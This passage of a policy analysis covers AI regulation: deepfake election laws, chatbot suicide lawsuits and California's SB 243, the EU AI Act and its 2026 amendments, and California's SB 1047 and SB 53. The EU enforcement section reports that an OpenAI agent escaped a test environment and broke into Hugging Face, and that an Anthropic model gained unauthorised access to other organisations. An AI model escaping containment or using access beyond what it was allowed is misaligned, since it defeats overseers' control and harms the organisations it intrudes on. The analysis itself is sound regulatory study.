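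Montana's law was milder in that it required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The state's political practices commissioner had acted on complaints during the 2026 primaries, and Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, feared prosecution over advertisements he planned for the autumn. In September, a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee he worked with, but the order did not protect anyone else (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

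These rulings suggest that an election deepfake law is in danger if it singles out unflattering content, and that a disclaimer requirement may not be enough to save it. But most states' laws have not yet faced a decisive test, and higher courts may disagree with Mendez.

### Did deepfakes change the 2024 elections?

There is little sign that deepfakes swayed the 2024 elections. The robocalls that imitated Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary failed to stop him from winning it on write-in votes, even though he was not on the ballot. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during major elections that year.

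The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some candidates had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive deepfakes could have been made cheaply without AI, using actors, ordinary editing software or real footage with a false caption. The sample did not come from a complete list of deepfakes, so the exact share matters less than the comparison with older methods.

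This evidence doesn't prove that deepfakes had no effect. Fact-checkers see public posts more easily than telephone calls and private messages, and researchers can't rerun an election without a particular video. A fake released the night before a close local vote could matter a great deal even if national elections are unaffected. One election year without a decisive deepfake is also weak evidence about the next, because rare events can be absent for years and the tools have improved since.

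Alarm about deepfakes may itself have done some damage. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the "liar's dividend," in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people believe that fakes are everywhere. Heavy publicity about deepfakes could therefore make voters worse informed even if few of them ever see one.

California's two laws do badly by every measure. Neither survived its first court challenge. AB 2839 was in force for about two weeks, and the state never had a real chance to enforce AB 2655, so neither can have had much effect on the risk. The problem was real, but evidence from 2024 suggests it was smaller than legislators feared, and the remedies they chose were especially easy to challenge. A few more months of drafting might have produced a law still in force in 2026.

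### The deaths and the lawsuits

Companion chatbots are AI programs that hold long, personal conversations, often as a friend or a fictional character. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son in Florida that February. He had used the service for months and become attached to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death that April. He had first used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. More families sued in the following months.

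The families argue that the companies designed their products to keep users talking, and that the chatbots deepened the teenagers' isolation instead of directing them to someone who could help. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

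### What California required and what it rejected

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that operate companion chatbots. They must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which must include referring users to a crisis service;
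- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images;
- report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their procedures and on how many crisis referrals they made.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

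On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Newsom supported the aim but wrote that such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

His objection depends on how courts would have interpreted "foreseeably capable". Language models give different answers to the same question, and no developer can test every conversation in advance. On a strict reading, almost any chatbot is capable of a harmful reply, so companies could have complied only by excluding children. Supporters could answer that the law already bars manufacturers from selling toys they can't make safe. That comparison is strongest for chatbots built to simulate friendship or romance, and weaker for a general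 assistant that teenagers also use for homework.

After the veto, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a California ballot measure with similar aims. OpenAI proposed a weaker one, and in January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into a single measure that included age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require companies to verify users' ages. New York had already begun enforcing a law that requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services.

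### How common is the harm?

In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, published in July 2025, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The definition included general assistants such as ChatGPT when people used them for companionship.

That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure indicates how many people in serious distress talk to the chatbot, but not whether doing so helps or harms them. Suicidal thoughts are also common among young people who have never used a chatbot. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year.

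These base rates make individual cases hard to interpret. If 72% of teenagers had tried a chatbot and chatbots had no influence on suicide, about 72% of the teenagers who died by suicide would still have tried one, so counting such deaths proves little. The lawsuits contain better evidence because the families have records of what the chatbots wrote. These records can show that a product responded badly to a child in danger, but not what would have happened without it.

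Controlled studies are scarce. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed nearly 1,000 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest daily users reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, but people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A national survey published that year in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that most of those who had done so found it helpful. Feeling helped is weak evidence of benefit, but it is a reason to consider what users would lose under a ban.

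### Panic or neglect?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argues that such laws are panic legislation. In The Fulcrum's *Beware of Panic Policies*, he says legislators should resist acting when fear is highest, though he accepts that AI tools have had tragic outcomes for several young people and says he had mental health problems himself as a child. He borrows two examples from the law professor Steve Calandrillo and his co-author Nolan Anderson.

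In November 2001, while the public was anxious about air travel, the American Academy of Pediatrics proposed requiring a separate seat for every infant on a plane. Children under two could fly free on a parent's lap. The aviation regulator rejected the idea because the extra fare would lead some families to drive instead. Kuran and Sunstein saw the same danger in the 1996 flight security measures. Another group of paediatricians calculated that even if nobody switched to driving and the seat cost only $20 a trip, the rule would cost about $4.3 million per year of life saved.

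In the second example, a proposal for stronger school buses after several fatal crashes in the 1960s and 1970s would have raised their price by 25%. Districts with little money would probably have kept their old, less safe buses for longer.

Frazier applies the same reasoning to chatbots. The reported cases may not be typical of users. There are too few psychiatrists for the children who need them, especially in rural and poor areas, and a law that stigmatises AI may put people off tools that help.

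Both of Frazier's examples depend on what people would do instead. Families would have driven, and districts would have kept old buses. For chatbots, the question is whether a lonely teenager without one would talk to a friend, talk to nobody, or find a less careful service abroad. Frazier offers no evidence on this, and neither do most supporters of a ban.

Frazier's argument therefore applies much more to AB 1064 than to SB 243. A law that might remove chatbots from children's lives could do serious harm if some of those children have nothing better. SB 243 leaves the chatbots in place and requires companies to refer people in crisis to human help, which is more useful given the shortage of psychiatrists he describes. Its main cost is writing and running the procedures, which companies with millions of users can spread across them.

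Supporters of the laws reply that governments had neglected the danger. Companies had given millions of children access to products that imitate friendship, with few rules written for such products and little independent research on them. Parents had no way to foresee the problem, and the companies held most of the data. OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal conversations two months after the Raine family sued. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged that a campaign built on vivid cases can be the only way to get attention for a neglected hazard, and this may be an example.

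The timing also makes "panic" a poor description of SB 243. Newsom signed it about 20 months after the Florida death and a year after Garcia sued, whereas Congress responded to WorldCom far faster. Legislators had a choice between two bills, and the more drastic one failed.

Even so, some of SB 243's measures may do little. Character.AI already showed users a notice that its characters' words were made up, but Garcia's son still became attached to one. A reminder every three hours will miss a child who has many short conversations. The duties to protect minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, which gives a careless company an advantage over one that checks. The crisis procedure seems more promising because it applies to everyone and takes effect when someone is in danger.

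It is too early to say how well companies comply, since the first annual reports are not due until July 2027. Those reports will count referrals but not how many people got help. Referrals could rise because chatbots detect distress better or because more users are in distress. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations that November, both before SB 243 took effect. The law did not require either change. The lawsuits and a federal inquiry into companion chatbots that began in September are at least as likely as the law to explain these changes, and they will make it hard to isolate the law's effect.

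SB 243 has a better chance in court than the election laws had. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people write, but a chatbot's operator supplies the words itself. No higher court has settled whether the protection covers chatbots. The law also mostly requires warnings and procedures rather than banning opinions. The annual reports it requires give legislators a regular reason to review it, even if no further death puts the subject back in the news.

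## ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act was the first law anywhere to regulate AI as a whole. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the draft in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and not in response to a scare. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still amending the draft when ChatGPT launched, and they added rules for models like the one behind it. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Less than two years later, the EU postponed much of the original law but kept the rules added after ChatGPT on schedule.

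### Risk tiers for particular uses

Kaminski and Selbst (2026) trace the Act's structure to EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer has to make sure that a toy or a lift is safe before selling it. The Commission applied this approach to AI by sorting systems according to their use:

- It banned a few uses outright, such as subliminal manipulation likely to harm people.
- It classed others as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Providers would have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.
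- It required only a notice for chatbots and deepfakes, so that people would know AI was involved.
- It placed no new duties on the rest, such as spam filters.

The high-risk tier had two parts. One covered AI that helps keep a regulated product safe, such as a medical device. The other was a list of eight areas, including education, hiring, policing and border control.

The Commission had spent three years on plans, expert guidelines and consultations, but it still had little evidence for this list. *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2022) compared the proposal with a 2020 consultation that drew 1,216 responses. Respondents who wrote comments tended to prefer separate rules for each sector, yet the Commission proposed one law for all sectors. Only 21.6% endorsed its definition of high risk. Grozdanovski and De Cooman concluded that the Commission had largely made up its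 mind beforehand.

The second figure is less damaging than it looks. About 63% of respondents did not answer that question and only 4.5% disagreed, so supporters outnumbered opponents by nearly five to one. A consultation also measures opinion rather than harm. A more serious problem is that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce, as the Commission admitted in its impact assessment, which Ebers (2024) quotes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Ebers adds that no EU document explains how the Commission chose the areas on the list.

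Supporters can reply that EU courts let regulators act on weak evidence to prevent harm, as Grozdanovski and De Cooman acknowledge. Evidence was also scarce partly because nobody was collecting it.

Ebers thinks the list catches some harmless tools. Software that finds duplicate records can fall under it because of the sector that uses it, and the provider must then document why it is not dangerous. He also objects that the Act does not account for benefits. An AI system that doctors cannot fully interpret may diagnose patients more accurately than a transparent one. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that such a benefit outweighs the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows this argument. CCIA Europe, an industry association, supported his research, though his examples are easy to check against the Act's text.

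Other critics think the Act is too weak. *The European Union's AI Act*, published by Cambridge University Press, argues that the Act may protect fundamental rights far less than it promises, because it leaves many key tasks to AI providers themselves.

### How a product launch changed the law

Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* points out that product safety rules work when a product has one purpose, because someone can assess the risks of that purpose. A large language model can write a poem or rank job applicants, so it had no clear place in the Commission's risk tiers until someone chose a use for it.

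ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event because it was a popular product that worked, whereas the events behind the other laws had caused deaths, losses or fraud. It still made an abstract subject easy to picture. It reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and legislators could try it for themselves.

Legislators knew about the gap in the draft before ChatGPT launched. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned about it in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and France developed the idea in 2022. The Council agreed on some duties for such systems at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Uuk believes the launch simply made the problem politically impossible to ignore.

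Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, instead writes that legislators, heavily influenced by ChatGPT, insisted on the new regime in their final negotiations. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the rules, so he is defending his own work, but his dates show that the idea came before ChatGPT. Under either account, ChatGPT may have made the rules stricter.

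Early in 2023, members of the European Parliament reportedly proposed adding deepfakes, and AI-written text that readers could mistake for a person's, to the high-risk list, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. This first response was crude, because it could have put a chatbot's birthday message in the same class as software that decides who gets a job. By June Parliament had adopted a different plan, with duties for the companies that build the underlying models. The Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023) credits the EU's slow, multistage procedure with giving legislators the chance to fill the gap in the draft law. The procedure also gave them time to drop the earlier proposal.

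### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority moved much faster, ordering OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. Its reasons included a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about OpenAI's legal right to train on personal information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data.

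The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT and then recovered. More people also began using tools to bypass such blocks.

The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Like the American ruling on fake Biden calls, the suspension of ChatGPT relied on an existing law, so it could take effect at once. It led to some privacy changes within a month, but a privacy law could not deal with most of the other risks from such models.

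### The compromise of December 2023

In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for the underlying models. They proposed that companies follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

The negotiators reached a deal in December that kept binding rules but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, though open-source providers have fewer duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

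Meyers criticises this regime for assuming that a model's developer can vouch for everything built on it. Many models now learn from the output of other companies' models, so a developer may not know enough to do so. The Commission's impact assessment dates from 2021, two years before the final rules, so it could not have settled this question.

### Provisions designed to change

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of calculations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the text would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put the model above it. Outside estimates put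 GPT-4 above the threshold but the model behind the first version of ChatGPT below it.

Ebers objects that risk also depends on how people use a model and how well its developer trained it, and that smaller models can outperform larger ones. He also argues, citing research by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, that the threshold was mainly political, since France and Germany had lobbied successfully to keep their start-ups below it.

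Size is a crude measure, as it was in the American rule for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. But Congress had to pass a new law to move that threshold, whereas the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either body extends the period. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the stricter class, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong there.

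The Commission's power to change the number lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, which reverses the default of a sunset clause. Either body can also revoke the power at any time.

American legislators have adopted similar compute thresholds. But Meyers emphasises that flexibility creates a risk for investors, who may fund a product expecting light rules, only for the Commission to impose heavier ones. He advises regulators to be cautious in using their powers to expand the law.

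The details of compliance are in a code of practice, and the Commission can have the code revised without amending the Act. The code was published in July 2025, after nearly a thousand participants helped draft it. Uuk reports that more than twenty companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

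Meyers is less impressed by how the code was drafted. He reads the Act as leaving most of the drafting to model developers and national regulators, but the Commission gave civil society groups a large say. Industry called the drafts unrealistic, while others feared that such detailed rules would turn safety into box-ticking.

The duty to report serious incidents may matter most for keeping the rules up to date, because it gives regulators evidence between public scares. Providers of systemic-risk models must report these incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code's deadlines range from two days for infrastructure disruption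 to fifteen for some other harms, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### The backlash and the Digital Omnibus

In influential 2024 reports for EU institutions, former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi blamed complicated regulation for part of Europe's weak growth. Meyers adds that only about 13% of European firms were using AI and that technology companies had sometimes delayed new features in Europe at least partly because of the Act.

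It is hard to tell from these facts how much harm the Act did. Most of its requirements had not yet taken effect, and Meyers himself accepts that other causes seem to matter much more to Europe's growth than regulation. But the political pressure was strong. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, which a Commission spokesman ruled out.

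Four months later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments, proposed to delay the high-risk rules. The Act had been in force for only 15 months. John Coffee had observed that Europe was slow to retreat from its post-2008 financial reforms, but it retreated much faster from the AI Act.

The official reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, according to the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but companies were still waiting for a standard on how to demonstrate accuracy. The problem was real, though the EU and its member states were largely responsible for it.

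The Commission wanted the new start dates to depend on when standards and other guidance were ready, as FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* explains. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fixed dates are harder to manipulate. Companies help write the standards, so tying the dates to them would have given companies a reason to work slowly. American banks gained from a similar delay when agencies failed to finish the rules on bonuses.

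The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied (Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

| Provision | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
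| Notices for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses on the list | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

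The delay could permanently exempt some products. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new start date of December 2027 is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling identical copies. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before that date and then avoid significant design changes. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

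The amendments also removed most of the Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery, which separate machinery rules will cover. Employers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI; they only have to take measures that support staff in learning about it. But the amendments also gave the AI Office new powers over AI products that companies build on their own models and over AI in the largest online platforms.

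The rules on AI models that legislators added after ChatGPT have stayed closer to schedule than those the Commission drafted in calmer times. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which is hostile to the Act, points out that the high-risk categories and the elaborate network of authorities in 27 countries predate the rush over ChatGPT. The model rules were easier to put into practice because they apply to a few dozen companies, have a single enforcer and already had a code of practice. These features help explain why the rules survived, but do not show that they reduce risk.

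### A new ban after the Grok scandal

The last row of the table shows a new prohibition. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. In January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include a ban on such systems, but Parliament's March 2026 position did. The final law mentions the spread of "nudification" apps but does not name Grok. Still, the scandal very likely prompted the ban, given the timing, and some of the lawmakers who pressed for it cited Grok.

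The law bans selling an AI system designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans selling a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such material without significant technical changes. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

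This wording avoids the main flaw in AB 1064, the California bill that would have barred children from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms. Almost any image generator is capable of producing a prohibited picture, but a European provider can comply by taking effective precautions. Legislators drafted the ban within months of a scandal but with some care, perhaps because they could attach it to a bill already under discussion. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

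### The first enforcement

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on time, on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

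The first serious test involves two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

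Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal AI Act cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not fined anyone under these rules.

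*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that arise from development, and those duties had applied for almost a year when the agents escaped. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches, but the code cannot extend the Act's legal scope.

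If the exemption does apply to escapes during testing, the Act has a gap where the most capable models it covers have caused trouble. The Commission can change the compute threshold by itself, but only Parliament and the Council can change which activities the law covers.

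## California's vetoed bill and the narrower state laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature tried to regulate the most capable AI systems, which lawmakers call frontier models and usually identify by the computing power used to train them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, and a year later signed a narrower law, SB 53. Both dealt with catastrophes that had not yet happened. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026 then tested California's choices.

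### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024. No disaster or other sudden event had prompted it. Its supporters relied on forecasts, early tests of existing models, and warnings from prominent researchers, which had become more common since ChatGPT's release. The bill's findings stated only that future AI might help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.

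The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses in August, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. The compute threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon a model helped create, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered similar damage by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act would be a serious crime when committed by a person.

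Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies others had downloaded. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially assist a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Data centres would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

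The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, so a company would not have been liable for every harm its model caused. The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

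### The campaign over the bill and the veto

The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did Elon Musk. After legislators adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and many venture capital investors opposed it, as did OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

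The most substantial objection concerned models that anyone can download and modify. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for modified copies unless someone else had retrained the model at great expense. Critics argued that developers can't supervise the thousands of people who might modify their models, so companies would stop publishing them, which would hurt the universities and start-ups that depend on them. Supporters replied that the bill asked only for reasonable care. They also thought these models needed more testing before release, because a release can't be reversed and people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Both arguments have merit, and resolving the disagreement depends on knowing how dangerous the best downloadable models are, which nobody could measure well in 2024.

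Legislators had already softened the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a March version that would have created a state body to oversee the development of frontier AI models. The final version replaced that body with a nine-member board that had a narrower role. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

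Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for risky purposes. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

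His first objection was partly right. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million condition was fixed in the statute, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. But that is a reason to widen the bill, not to reject it. The law Newsom signed a year later used the same compute threshold and placed its heaviest duties on an even smaller group of companies, so his stated reasons can't fully explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other.

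### Did exaggerated warnings cause the backlash?

In Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year's debate, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that campaigners she calls "doomers" frightened the public, used the fear to promote strict and vaguely written rules, and so provoked a backlash. Her two main examples are SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act. She estimates that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good, had put $1.6 billion into groups concerned with extinction from AI. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, she is describing well-funded availability entrepreneurs.

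Weiss-Blatt is more persuasive about the movement's most extreme proposals than about the bill Newsom vetoed. Some of the proposals she cites look overcautious in hindsight. The Center for AI Safety had earlier suggested banning downloadable models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, which would have covered Meta's Llama 2. People have since used many models above that level without a catastrophe. But SB 1047 set its threshold a thousand times higher and did not ban downloadable models.

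The rival explanation is that companies lobbied against rules that would have cost them money, and they plainly did lobby. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying also weakened SB 53 before it passed. Some opponents of SB 1047 also exaggerated, warning that developers could go to prison. That claim relied on a perjury provision in early drafts, which legislators removed in August.

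The passage of SB 53 fits the lobbying explanation better. It addressed the same catastrophes as SB 1047, including biological weapons and loss of control, and two of the same groups sponsored it. If disbelief in those dangers had defeated the first bill, the second should have failed as well. The main change was a lighter burden on companies. Newsom also accepted the danger in his veto message, so there is little sign that overheated warnings had made him doubt it. Weiss-Blatt could reply that the panic had produced a bill so extreme that only a much weaker one could pass. Her explanation may also apply better to Washington, where the incoming Trump administration was openly hostile to warnings about extinction. Neither side has good evidence about Newsom's own motives.

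### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the subject. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. They published a draft in March 2025 and their final report in June. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group recommended transparency and incident reporting, among other measures. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies would design their own safeguards but have to disclose them, and the government would have ways to check what they disclose.

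Wiener already had a small bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains that on 9 July he added publication and reporting duties based on the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis called the result narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch". Anthropic endorsed it, and other large companies opposed it less fiercely than they had SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

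The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), allows a close comparison.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and companies covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ calculations; heaviest duties only for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish a protocol that meets the standard of reasonable care, and follow it | Publish a framework on ten listed topics, and follow it |
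| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability and yearly audit | Both required | Neither required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
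| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Updating the definitions | An agency changes the compute thresholds each year, with a board's approval | An agency sends recommendations to the legislature each year |

SB 53's most important concession is that it sets no minimum level of safety. A company must explain how it judges and reduces catastrophic risks, but it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The $1 million fine is also small, equal to 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The whistleblower protections leave out most of the people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer on another team. Winshell (2025) traces this gap to late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

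In return, California got SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature noted that the main developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made those promises legal duties, so the state can fine a large company for breaking its own framework even if nobody has been hurt, which SB 1047's fines would not have allowed. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's condition that a model cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, training a model with 10²⁶ calculations will eventually cost less than that, and SB 53 will still cover models that SB 1047 would have excluded.

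SB 53 is harder to correct, however. SB 1047 would have let an agency adjust the compute thresholds by regulation, much as the European Commission can. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a bill to make them.

### New York and Colorado

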